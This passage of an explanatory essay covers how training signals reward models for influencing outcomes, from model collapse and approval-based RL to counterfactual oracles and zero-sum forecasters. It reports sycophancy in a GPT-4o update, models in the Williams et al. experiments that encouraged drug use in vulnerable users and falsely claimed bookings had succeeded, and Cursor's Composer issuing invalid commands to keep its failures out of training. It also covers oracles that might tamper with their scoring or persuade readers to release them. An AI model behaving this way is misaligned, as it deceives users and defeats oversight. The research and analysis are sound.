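| Predicting the next token of a stored corpus | Text that already exists | Not within one run, but later corpora may contain the model's text |
| Fine-tuning on ideal responses | Responses from people or earlier models | Not within one run, but its responses may help train a successor |
| Reinforcement learning with a fixed grader | A score for each response | The response determines the score but doesn't change the grader |
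| Reinforcement learning on user reactions | Approval or continued use | Yes, by influencing the user |
| Reinforcement learning on forecasts of past events | Recorded outcomes | No |
| Reinforcement learning on forecasts of open events | Outcomes that occur later | Yes, if people act on the forecasts |

Within one run, the first stage is offline training, because the corpus supplies every outcome in advance. At each point in the text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually follows. A bad guess doesn't affect later predictions, because the model continues from the stored words, not its own guess.

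Training with a fixed grader falls between training on a fixed corpus and training on user reactions. The model can raise its score by finding responses that the grader overrates, but its responses don't change the grader, whereas they may change a user's mood, beliefs or behaviour.

### Text written by earlier models

From one generation of models to the next, the corpus does change. People publish text that models wrote, and developers collect some of it for the next corpus. Hardt treats this loop as a case of retraining. For a given context, let P* be the distribution of the next token in human text and Pₜ the distribution that the model predicts in round t. Let λ be the share of generated text in each new corpus. If the next model reproduces its corpus exactly, then

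Pₜ₊₁ = (1 − λ)P* + λPₜ,

and therefore

Pₜ − P* = λᵗ(P₀ − P*).

Suppose "approved" follows "the bank" 30% of the time in human text, but the first model gives it a probability of 50%. If the previous model generates 80% of each new corpus, the next three models give it probabilities of 46%, 42.8% and 40.2%. After ten rounds, the probability is about 32%. Each round multiplies the remaining distance from 30% by the generated share, which corresponds to ε in the coin example.

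The first model's error can still go to zero if the share of human text shrinks over time. Hardt's general condition is that the shares must add up to infinity. If the successive shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the fraction of the error that remains after t rounds is 1/(t + 1). If they are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, about 29% of the error is never removed.

With no human text, λ is 1 and the model does not change under the formula, so "approved" stays at 50% in every generation. This is a poor result but not a collapse. The degeneration that researchers have seen in experiments must therefore come from something the formula omits, mainly the fact that real corpora are finite samples.

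The best-known experiments are by Shumailov and colleagues (2024). According to *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026), they repeatedly trained a language model called OPT and two other kinds of generative model on generated data. Errors first accumulated, making the models drift from the original distribution, and later rare events disappeared permanently. Alemohammad and colleagues (2023) had found a similar loss of variety in image generators. These results made "model collapse" a widespread worry.

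Rare events can disappear from a corpus by chance. If a phrase has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the corpus has 1,000 places where it could occur, the chance that it never occurs is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A model that learns only from this corpus may then give the phrase a probability of zero, in which case it can't generate the phrase for its successors. A narrower corpus is also easier to predict, so the training loss can fall from one generation to the next while the models get worse, much as the bank's loss fell when its borrowers became more predictable.

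Fresh human text brings lost phrases back and limits the random drift in the frequency of common ones. If each corpus is a large new sample with a share λ of model-written text, the typical error in a phrase's frequency settles at about 1/√(1 − λ²) times the error from an all-human corpus of the same size. The error is 2.3 times as large with 10% human text and seven times as large with 1%. With no human text, the error keeps growing until the phrase either vanishes or displaces its alternatives.

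*Technohybridism* (2026) reports Gerstgrasser and colleagues' (2024) finding that models can also avoid collapse when generated data accumulate alongside the real data instead of replacing them. Each new batch is then a smaller fraction of the pool, so its random errors matter less. If the pool starts with one human batch and every later batch is generated and the same size, the variance of a phrase's frequency never exceeds about 1.64 times its value after the first batch.

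A growing pool also preserves early mistakes. Hardt shows that if a fraction s of each addition is human text, the first model's influence shrinks only as t⁻ˢ, where t is the number of rounds. With s = 0.1, halving the remaining error takes about 1,000 times as many rounds as have already passed. If developers instead discarded the old data each round and trained on new data that was 10% human text, halving the error would take about seven rounds.

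Researchers still disagree about how serious the problem is in practice. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), who argue that the severity of collapse depends on strong assumptions and may be lower in realistic settings. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers repeatedly fine-tuned a pretrained language model of 125 million parameters on encyclopedia text containing 0%, 10% or 100% real data. The model degenerated without real data, but 10% per round prevented collapse and kept the output reasonable.

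*Preventing Model Collapse* (2026), by contrast, cites evidence that small, fixed proportions of real data are not enough to prevent collapse. A review from the same year, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, reports a proof that stability requires a sufficiently high proportion of real data. The disagreement is partly about what counts as stable. Hardt's calculation assumes an unlimited corpus and a model that reproduces it exactly, so any fixed share of human text suffices. With finite samples, a small share still stops the drift but leaves a larger error, and an imperfect model adds more errors in every round. The 125-million-parameter experiment suggests that a 10% share can be enough, but it tested only one small model that had already learned from human text.

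These calculations all assume that generated text enters the next corpus unselected, but people publish the outputs they like. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* mentions a 2024 result that if a reward model picks which examples to keep, repeated retraining gradually optimizes for that model's preferences. Suppose two phrasings are equally common in human writing, but people are twice as likely to publish a generated text if it contains the first. If each new corpus is entirely generated, the first phrasing's share rises from 50% to 67%, 80% and then 89% over three generations. If half of each corpus is unaffected human text, the share settles at 64%. Next-token training does not reward influence within a run, but over several generations it can favour whatever makes people spread a model's text.

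Human writing may not stay independent of the model either. *Technohybridism* argues that machine-written language can change a community's language without retraining, because people and institutions adopt some of it. If half of a corpus is generated and people's own writing has moved a fifth of the way towards the model's, λ is effectively 0.6 rather than 0.5. A developer who removed every generated document would still be training on text partly shaped by the model.

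### Approval as the reward

A thumbs-up is a user's reaction to a model's response, not an outcome that the model predicts. A developer can reward a credit model for accuracy and ignore its effect on borrowers, but rewarding a language model for thumbs-ups means rewarding its effect on users. Reinforcement learning makes responses that earn more approval more likely, so it follows the part of the gradient that ordinary training on live outcomes leaves out. The model can earn approval with a correct answer, but also with flattery or a false claim that the user can't check.

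OpenAI's account of an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, shows how this can go wrong in a large product. The company finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

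The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), copied on the company's forum, OpenAI also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT evolves over time.

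User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and released the update because users had responded well. It later said this decision was wrong. The trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because it measured much the same approval that training had just increased.

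The evidence about the cause is weaker than the evidence about the behaviour. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data, and described its explanation as an early assessment. It did not report the effect of removing the thumbs-up signal alone.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta varied the weight of user approval separately. They measured approval by the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that users of the Meta AI chatbot can add to a message. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which messages would receive a Love reaction, then used it alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety to train three versions of a 70-billion-parameter chatbot. They randomly assigned users to the versions, each of which answered at least a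 million prompts.

| Weight on predicted Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to about 28 extra reactions per 100,000 messages. The chatbots became more cheerful, and the largest gains came in role-playing, relationship support and companionship. With the highest weight, the helpfulness score fell by 16%. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual answers.

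The farewells show how a reward model can treat a correlation as a causal effect. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The trained chatbots therefore tended to end conversations, and they asked about half as many follow-up questions. The most heavily optimized version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing. Like the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death from pneumonia, the link between goodbyes and hearts was present in the data but was a poor basis for choosing actions.

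Meta's reward model learned from stored reactions, so this training was offline in one sense. The incentive to influence users remained, because the records contained earlier responses and their effects on people. Training on stored data avoids rewarding influence when the model learns to predict those data, but here the developers used the data to choose responses that would get a particular reaction.

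### Models that learned to target vulnerable users

Meta optimized against a reward model that didn't change during training. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the full loop, in which each new version of the model talks to users and learns from their reactions. They simulated the users with other language models for ethical and practical reasons.

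The experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. In each round, the model held conversations with simulated users, who gave positive or negative feedback. The researchers then trained the model on this feedback using Kahneman-Tversky Optimization to produce the next version. The experiments used about 128,000 different conversation openings in four kinds of setting.

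| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talk | Supporting a user's wish to do something harmful | To encourage it, including drug use and violence |
| Booking a trip with a broken tool | Not mentioning the error | To claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice about a risky action | A user who tried it and had a good experience | To leave out the dangers and push the user towards it |
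| Political questions | Agreement with the user | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The initial model behaved well almost everywhere except in some of the advice conversations. But harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. The method explores only by sampling varied responses, so slight differences in tone must have been enough to lead it towards responses that earned more approval. The same pattern appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

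The advice setting most resembles the steering in the lending example. The model's first message changes what the user does, and the result of that action changes the user's later feedback. In the other settings, the model mostly exploits what the user already wants or cannot see.

In these experiments, the researchers first assumed that every user would reward harmful responses, which is unrealistic for therapy-like conversations. They therefore repeated that part with a mixed population, in which most users gave better feedback for sound advice and only a minority approved of harmful encouragement. Even when this minority was 2% of users, the model learned to recognize these users from their background information and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them.

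The small percentage offers little protection because the model can respond differently to different people. If it had to give everyone the same advice, encouraging drug use would please 2% of users and displease the rest, so training would discourage that advice. Once the model can tell the groups apart, it can encourage drug use among the 2% without losing approval from the other 98%. The simulated profiles of vulnerable users hinted that they were gullible or overdependent, which made them easier to identify, but the researchers report that the effect persisted without this particular cue.

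After this change, scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were often about the same, and with 2% of users vulnerable they did not differ from the initial model's. Adding general safety data during training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when it made up 75% of the data. A second language model was also used to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting this stopped the false claims of success, but the trained model learned to ask whether the user really wanted to travel, which the filter was less likely to catch.

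The experiments show that a fairly simple training method will find and exploit a vulnerable minority of users if one exists and is recognizable. They don't show how often real users would reward such behaviour, because the feedback came from models that the researchers had instructed, and the researchers call the advice setting unrealistic. The experiments also didn't confirm the expectation that longer horizons make manipulation worse. With conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable, and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly compared with one or two steps.

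### Products that update within hours

ChatGPT's updates were months apart, but Cursor, which makes a code editor, has trained models on user behaviour much more quickly. In a company post from September 2025, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next training step takes one and a half to two hours.

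In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model should therefore make a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The company released new versions rapidly because it used a policy gradient method, which needs data from the version it is improving. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. Most of the improvement came from withholding suggestions that users would have rejected.

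By March 2026, Cursor was using a similar method for Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a new version can be released as often as every five hours. In randomized comparisons, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages from users fell by 3.13%.

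Composer also learned two behaviors that increased its reward without improving its work. The company had been discarding training examples that contained invalid tool commands, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of the training data. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. The company now counts invalid commands as failures, and it changed the reward after monitoring showed that the agent was making fewer edits.

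In both cases the agent influenced which examples the training process scored, whereas the chatbots in the earlier experiments influenced what users thought. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that live training makes such tricks more likely but also easier to catch, because people trying to get work done are less forgiving than a simulated test. They add that a higher reward means a better model if the reward truly captures what users want, which is an important condition. Programmers eventually find out whether code works, and an edit that fails tends not to stay in the code. The simulated travellers could not see that their booking had failed, so their approval did not show whether the agent had done what they wanted.

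### Training models to forecast events

Developers can score a forecasting model's probabilities with a proper scoring rule once the event is over, and several recent projects use that score as the reward for reinforcement learning. Whether this training can reward the model for influencing the event depends on when the event happened and who saw the forecast.

Most of these projects use questions that have already been resolved. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket. The model forecasts each event as of several past dates, and for each forecast it can search only for news available by that date. All these dates fall after the release of the initial model, GLM-4.5-Air, so it cannot have memorized the outcomes. Training lowered the model's Brier score, the squared loss summed over the possible outcomes, from 0.731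 to 0.626 on one set of later questions and from 0.612 to 0.528 on another.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, applied the same general approach to a model with 32 billion parameters. The model's Brier score improved by 27%, and it outperformed a model from the same family with seven times as many parameters. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) used about 50,000 questions with free-form answers and 2,000 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. On the free-form questions it added a reward for correct answers, because the Brier score alone offered little reward for attempting hard ones.

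In their analysis of the training method, Ye and colleagues assume that the model's sampled forecasts are independent of the outcome, given the available evidence. This holds for resolved events but may not for forecasts that people read and act on.

By the same analysis, exaggerated forecasts are not necessarily a sign of steering. A common reinforcement learning method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. It usually also divides the difference by the spread of the group's rewards. Suppose the evidence justifies a forecast of 70% and the sampled forecasts cluster closely around it. Their Brier scores vary 7/3 times as much when the event doesn't happen as when it does, so dividing by the spread gives too much weight to cases where it happens. The training target moves to about 84%, even though no forecast has affected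 the outcome. Ye and colleagues left out the division. In their experiments, including it made the probabilities worse but barely changed how often the model's top choice was right.

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out that when a model is trained on resolved questions, the answers may already be in its earlier training data, so a high score may reflect memory instead of foresight. Open questions remove this risk because their outcomes have not yet occurred, but that also means the forecast may influence the outcome.

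Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, trained three small models on questions whose answers were not yet known. Every evening, their system collects up to 500 questions that should be resolved the next day, and an agent searches the web and gives a probability for each. The following evening, the system looks up the outcomes, computes the squared loss and updates the model. It drops the questions that have no retrievable answer by then, about 36% of the total. Over eight days of training, accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved.

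This is online training, but the forecasts probably don't influence the outcomes. The paper doesn't describe publishing the forecasts or basing decisions on them. Many of the questions also concern things that a forecast could hardly change, such as whether the high temperature in Dallas will be between 84 and 85°F. Public forecasts could more easily affect other outcomes, such as which words Google will use during its next earnings call, because the speakers could read the forecast beforehand.

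*From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) warns that AI forecasts could influence decision-makers, markets or public opinion and so help bring about what they predict. It does not measure this effect. A large effect would require many people to see a forecast, trust it and be able to change the outcome, as with the newspaper's forecasts of a bank run.

Even when a published forecast changes the outcome, the training method affects whether the forecast is rewarded for that change. Suppose a lender samples four forecasts for a borrower with a poor record, three of 75% and one of 83.3%, and acts on the highest. The borrower's risk of default becomes 76.7%. If the lender scores all four forecasts on that one loan, as GRPO would, the exaggerated forecast has an expected loss of 0.183 and the others 0.179. The exaggeration made the loan easier to predict, but this lowers the loss of all four forecasts,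 and training discourages the exaggerated one because its loss is still the highest. If the lender instead uses each forecast for a different borrower and scores it on that borrower's loan, as in the bank's randomized trial, only the exaggerated forecast's loss is lowered, and training encourages it.

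## Keeping the training signal independent of the prediction's effects

When a lender scores several forecasts on the same loan, a forecaster gains nothing by exaggerating, but the loan's outcome still depends on the forecast the lender acted on. Several proposals aim to separate the training signal from the prediction's effects more fully. Developers can collect outcomes that no forecast has influenced, make forecasters compete so that they gain nothing by influencing outcomes, or exclude any training signal that comes from a prediction's effects.

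### Scoring only the answers nobody read

Much of this work began with oracles, AI systems whose only action is to answer questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a counterfactual oracle, which can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer. The system answers first, and a random draw then decides what happens. Usually the system shuts down with a reward of zero, and people read the answer. Occasionally the draw hides the answer, and an automatic process waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it. The reward is

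R = I × S(F, o),

where o is the answer, F is the true value, S is a proper scoring rule, and I is 1 if the answer stayed hidden and 0 otherwise. The best answer is therefore the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer, and the answer cannot change that value.

Suppose the bank makes 100,000 loans a year, half of them to borrowers with a poor record. It hides the forecast for a random 1% of the loans and scores the forecaster only on those. These 1,000 borrowers get the terms that go with a 50% forecast, and 70% of those with a poor record default, so the forecaster learns to predict 70% for such borrowers. On the other loans, the bank sees that forecast and sets worse terms, and 74% of borrowers with a poor record default. Raising the forecast to 83.3%, which minimized the deployed loss, would now increase the average loss on the scored loans to borrowers with a poor record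 from 0.21 to 0.228. It would also make defaults on the other loans more predictable, but those loans are not scored.

The drawback is that the forecast is four points too low for nearly everyone it describes. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this kind of error with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Without a published forecast, the profits were 25, 24 and so on down to 0. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of its original value plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6, and only a forecast of 10.5 would have come true. As training went on, the error on unpublished forecasts fell to zero, but the error on published ones did not. By the formula, a perfectly trained network would still have a mean squared error of about 19 on published forecasts.

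This kind of error is often welcome in warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want self-negating predictions. In Hudson's intensive care unit example, a counterfactual oracle would forecast a 90% risk of death, triggering extra care that cuts the risk to 20%. A forecaster that maximized its score would answer 70%, just too low to trigger the extra care.

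A bank that needs the rate under its actual terms can estimate how much forecasts influence that rate by comparing loans whose forecasts were hidden with loans whose forecasts were published. It can then calculate that a forecast of 75% would come true, without training the forecaster on any loan that a forecast influenced.

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019) restates the design in terms of ordinary machine learning. The model keeps training while it is in use, but only on randomly chosen cases, and in those cases only the scoring program receives its answer until the outcome is known. The model can therefore adapt to a recession, unlike a model trained once on old loans, while learning only from outcomes it did not influence. Armstrong found that the approach doesn't need a reward function and works with a plain sequence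 predictor.

Random withholding has another advantage over training on old loans, which cannot distinguish an honest rule from one that picks whichever forecast leads to the lowest loss. The model makes each forecast before anyone knows whether the loan will be used for training. If it exaggerates on loans where the bank will probably read the forecast, it also exaggerates on the hidden ones, and gradient descent corrects it. This works only if the model cannot predict the draw. If the bank hid forecasts only on Sundays, the model could learn to forecast differently on other days.

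Learning is slow, however. About 500 of the bank's hidden forecasts concern borrowers with a poor record, enough to estimate their default rate with a standard error of two percentage points, but a forecaster of annual events would wait a century, on average, for its first scored answer. In *Problems with counterfactual oracles*, a forum discussion, one commenter says that the many zero rewards for published answers could mislead the learner. Those zeros don't depend on the answer, so they add noise but don't change which answer is best. Another commenter suggests skipping the update when the answer is published.

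*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which answers go unread only in the system's model of the world. Users therefore get to read every answer, but developers have no real unread answers to check that model against.

### How a hidden answer can still have effects

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design as two parallel worlds, and people read the oracle's answer in only one of them. The reward depends only on the other world, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the world where its answer is read. In practice, the two worlds can be hard to keep separate.

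Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after hiding the first one's answer. Suppose the bank has two forecasters, and whenever it hides one's forecast, it uses the other's. Each then trains on borrowers whose terms depended on the other's forecast, and both forecasts climb towards 75%, as in retraining. Earlier answers can also have lasting effects, as when a newspaper hides today's forecast of a bank run but depositors still remember yesterday's.

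Effects that last from one case to the next matter if the forecaster is trying to improve its future scores. In a comment on *Oracle paper*, a reader asks whether the design assumes that the AI will "play nice". The reply is that developers choose the reward and can, in theory, confine it to a single episode. Gradient descent on each scored case gives no credit for making later cases easier, but selection between models can. Ofer, commenting on Dai's post, gives the example of an algorithm that keeps a model unchanged after a success and randomizes its parameters after a failure. In the long run, the surviving models are those whose behaviour leads to success in later episodes.

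The scoring program may be vulnerable as well. Another commenter, Alex Turner, objected that a physical machine computes the loss and that the oracle's output could affect it. Paul Christiano replied that gradient descent would not optimize for tampering, although a model that did tamper successfully would not be corrected. Dai concluded that a model aiming for accuracy and a model aiming for a low recorded loss behave identically until one of them has an opportunity to tamper. Telling them apart would require examining their internals.

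Hiding some answers also doesn't screen the ones that are published. *Problems with counterfactual oracles* raises the worry that a published answer might persuade its readers to release the AI from its restrictions. Another commenter replied that training doesn't push the AI towards such a message, so it would have to arise by chance, which the commenter thought extremely unlikely.

An automatic process cannot check the answers to some questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle can learn to answer this only if somebody tests the treatment even when the oracle's answer stays hidden. What the oracle learns therefore depends on how doctors treat patients whose forecasts they cannot see.

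### Holdout groups

A holdout group is a set of people whom an organisation handles without the model, often for months. A shop can exclude some customers from personalised offers, and a hospital can give only some of its doctors access to a risk score, as van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend for new models. Developers can then train or test the model on outcomes it has not influenced. A long exclusion can also reveal effects that build up over time, which withholding individual predictions would miss.

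The necessary size of the holdout group depends on its purpose. Suppose the bank's forecasts raise the default rate among borrowers with a poor record from 70% to 74%, and the bank wants an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level. If the holdout group contains 1% of customers and the rest serve as the comparison, the group needs about 1,040 such borrowers. Detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many. Rare outcomes also require larger groups. Estimating a 10% risk with a standard error of one percentage point takes 900 people, while estimating a 1% risk with the same relative precision (a standard error of 0.1 percentage points) takes 9,900.

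Training a model usually takes more data than detecting an effect. For a linear model with d parameters, learning from n held-out loans adds about 0.21d/n to the expected squared error. If the bank instead trained on loans made under the 70% forecast, it would learn a rate of 74% where the uninfluenced rate is 70%, which adds 0.04² = 0.0016 to the squared error. The holdout group is therefore the better training set only if it contains more than about 130 loans per parameter. This is feasible for a scorecard with ten parameters but not for a large neural network. The bank could train such a network on all the data and use the holdout group to correct its forecasts or choose between versions.

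Withholding predictions can do severe harm. If the intensive care unit handled 100 of its highest-risk patients without forecasts or extra care, about 70 who could have lived would die. An effect that large would be apparent after about ten patients in each group, so a trial could stop early. Smaller benefits take longer to establish. If a high-risk label raises graduation rates by 4.8 percentage points, the best estimate from Wisconsin, a trial would need about 1,360 pupils in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. About 65 pupils in the holdout group would miss graduating on time because they had no label.

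Unlike a trial, which ends, continued training requires a holdout group for as long as it runs. Once a hospital knows that its model saves lives, it will find it hard to justify withholding the model from some patients just to collect outcomes that the model hasn't influenced. It could introduce the model in different wards at random times until every ward has it, but this provides such data only during the rollout. It could also hold out only patients near the treatment threshold, for whom the decision matters least, but it would learn little from their outcomes about patients at higher or lower risk.

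Some people do better without a forecast. In the lending example, withholding the forecast lowers the default rate from 74% to 70% among borrowers with a poor record and raises it from 26% to 30% among borrowers with a good record.

Holdout groups work badly when people affect one another, as drivers do. A navigation company would have to switch its app off in whole cities, and ten cities provide little more than ten independent observations, no matter how many drivers live in them. A holdout group also fails if the organisation uses an older model for that group, because the older model's predictions influence the outcomes.

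### Forecasts for each possible action

To avoid hiding anything, the hospital could ask for two forecasts of the patient's risk, one with extra care and one without. If forecasts affect patients only through the choice of care, neither forecast can change the risk it describes. The hospital can score the forecast for the option the doctors choose, but it never learns whether the other was right.

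This allows the forecaster to influence the choice. An honest forecaster would report a 20% risk with extra care and 90% without it. The doctors would provide the care, and the forecaster's expected squared loss would be 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If it instead reported a 95% risk with extra care, the doctors would withhold the care, and the expected loss would fall to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The false forecast would not add to the loss, because it would never be compared with an outcome.

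Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no symmetric scoring rule can prevent this problem if the decision-maker always takes the action with the best forecast. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so its designer doesn't have to specify which outcomes are good. In their example, which Hudson repeats, a decision-maker wants a good outcome and can choose between two actions. The first succeeds half the time and the second a quarter of the time. Under the logarithmic score, an honest forecaster expects −0.693, because the decision-maker chooses the first action. If the forecaster instead claims that the first action succeeds only 20% of the time, the decision-maker chooses the second. The second action's outcome is more predictable, so the forecaster's expected score rises to −0.562.

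Earlier work offered two ways around the theorem, and Hudson finds problems with both. The first is for the decision-maker to choose at random, giving every action some chance, so that any forecast might be tested. But the hospital would then sometimes have to deny care to patients who need it, and actions with very small probabilities would require huge amounts of training data. The second is to reward the forecaster according to how good the outcome is. This requires a formula for everything the decision-maker values, which is often hard to specify.

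### Making forecasters compete

Hudson's own solution is to ask at least two forecasters and score each one relative to the others. For forecaster i, the score is

Sᵢ = s(pᵢ) − the average of s(pⱼ) over the other forecasters,

where s is a symmetric, strictly proper score for the forecast about the action taken. The scores always add up to zero. If an action makes the outcome easier to predict, all the forecasters benefit equally and the gain cancels out. Once the action is fixed, a forecaster can raise its score only by being more accurate.

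The decision-maker must also combine the forecasts in a suitable way. In Hudson's main theorem, the decision-maker takes the most favourable forecast for each action and then chooses the action that looks best. Suppose both forecasters falsely report a 95% risk with extra care, so the doctors withhold the care and both forecasters score zero. If one of them switches to the honest figure of 20%, the doctors provide the care. Under the squared loss, the honest forecaster beats its rival by (0.95 − 0.2)² = 0.5625 on average. Making a bad action look good also fails, because the doctors then take that action and an honest rival scores better.

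Hudson proves that honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium, meaning that no forecaster can gain by changing its report alone. In every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes its preferred action. Forecasts for other actions may be inaccurate, as long as they don't change the choice. If the decision-maker is willing to choose at random among several acceptable actions, the forecasts for all of those actions must be honest, and the decision-maker never has to risk a catastrophic action. Hudson also proves that, among symmetric scoring rules, only zero-sum rules of this type can provide the guarantee, and infers that honesty is unlikely to arise by accident.

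The main theorem assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, that the forecasters reach an equilibrium, and that the decision-maker has consistent preferences and follows its rule. Without the first assumption, a forecaster with better information about one action has a reason to promote it. If it knows that action's risk exactly and its rival is off by 20 percentage points, it gains 0.04 on average when the decision-maker takes that action, and nothing when both know the risk equally well. Hudson leaves the case of unequal information to future work.

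The list of actions must also be detailed enough. Hudson gives the example of a diner who asks only which restaurant to visit. The forecasts can still influence what the diner orders, for instance by making the diner expect a poor meal and choose something cheap. Long lists are manageable because the number of comparisons needed to find the best action grows only logarithmically with the number of actions.

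Hudson tested the method in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly initialized neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated user tended to choose the actions with the highest expected value. Training included the gradient through the user's choices so that an ordinary forecaster would learn to steer them, and it did. Its forecasts for the actions taken became the most accurate of any method, but its accuracy across all actions rose and then fell sharply, and the user's results stopped improving. With zero-sum training, both measures of accuracy increased, and the user ended up better off.

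One version of the zero-sum training used a frozen copy of the model as the rival. The two always made the same forecast, so their scores were equal whatever the user chose, and the model could not improve its zero-sum score by changing that choice. This left only the gradient for accuracy, as a stop-gradient would. Another version used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to get two slightly different forecasts from one model. Hudson found that, in models that had already learned to steer the user's choice, this version reduced steering faster and further than removing the gradient through that choice. Its advantage over the frozen-copy version was not statistically significant. The results held under other scoring and decision rules, but all came from one small artificial environment.

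### Training without any signal from consequences

Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper places the restriction on the training process itself. Their predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true, given a fixed dataset. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a summary by the organisation developing the system, uses a Brazilian footballer at the World Cup to illustrate the incentive they want to avoid. He could make an accurate forecast by predicting that Brazil will lose and then playing badly.

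Training must not favour or penalize a predictor for the effects of its answers in use, whether those effects have already occurred or are only expected or wanted. This requirement applies to the training objective, the rule for updating the model and the rule for choosing which saved version to keep. It is stricter than a stop-gradient, which still lets a model learn from outcomes it influenced, because it excludes such outcomes from the current training run.

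Bengio and colleagues also state the requirement mathematically, using relabellings of possible futures that leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. One such relabelling swaps heads and tails for every future toss of a fair coin. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats each predictor and its relabelled counterpart alike. A process that rewarded predictors for bringing about heads would fail this condition, because it would also have to reward their relabelled counterparts for bringing about tails.

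In one example from Bengio and colleagues, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and whatever probability of a rise the predictor forecasts, between 25% and 75%, becomes the actual probability. A predictor could push the number towards 5 by forecasting a likely rise whenever it is below 5 and a likely fall whenever it is above. A predictor with the right symmetry cannot do this, because if it pushes the number up at 3, it must push it down equally at −3. It could still push the number towards zero, which is its own mirror image, so the protection depends on what symmetries exist. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the symmetry requirement is hard to test from a system's behaviour and that its exact relationship to the requirement as stated in words needs further study.

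### Choosing which forecast to release

The restriction on training does not stop the predictor from estimating its own effects. It learns to answer questions about interventions, such as how many borrowers would default if the bank received a forecast of q. In the lending example, the answer for borrowers with a poor record is 0.6 + 0.2q. A separate program, called the scaffold, decides what to release and looks for a forecast that satisfies

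q = Q(y | x, do(forecast = q)),

where Q is the predictor's probability for statement y in context x, and "do" means that somebody sets the forecast to q. For the bank, the only solution is 75%.

The solutions in the bank-run example are 10%, 60% and 90%. The scaffold must choose among them by explicit, audited criteria. For example, if it preferred the forecast with the lowest predicted probability of harm, it would release 10%. Somebody still has to decide what counts as harm, but other people can inspect that decision.

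Sometimes no forecast would come true. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the scaffold could then release the forecast that comes closest, but this would be dangerous in the intensive care unit. The closest forecast there is 70%, which a score-maximizer would also choose. It triggers no extra care, so it is 20 points too low. Any higher forecast triggers the care and is too high by at least 50 points. The criteria may include safety, so the designers could instead release a higher forecast that they know to be wrong. Giving the doctors both conditional forecasts, 20% with extra care and 90% without it, would avoid this dilemma.

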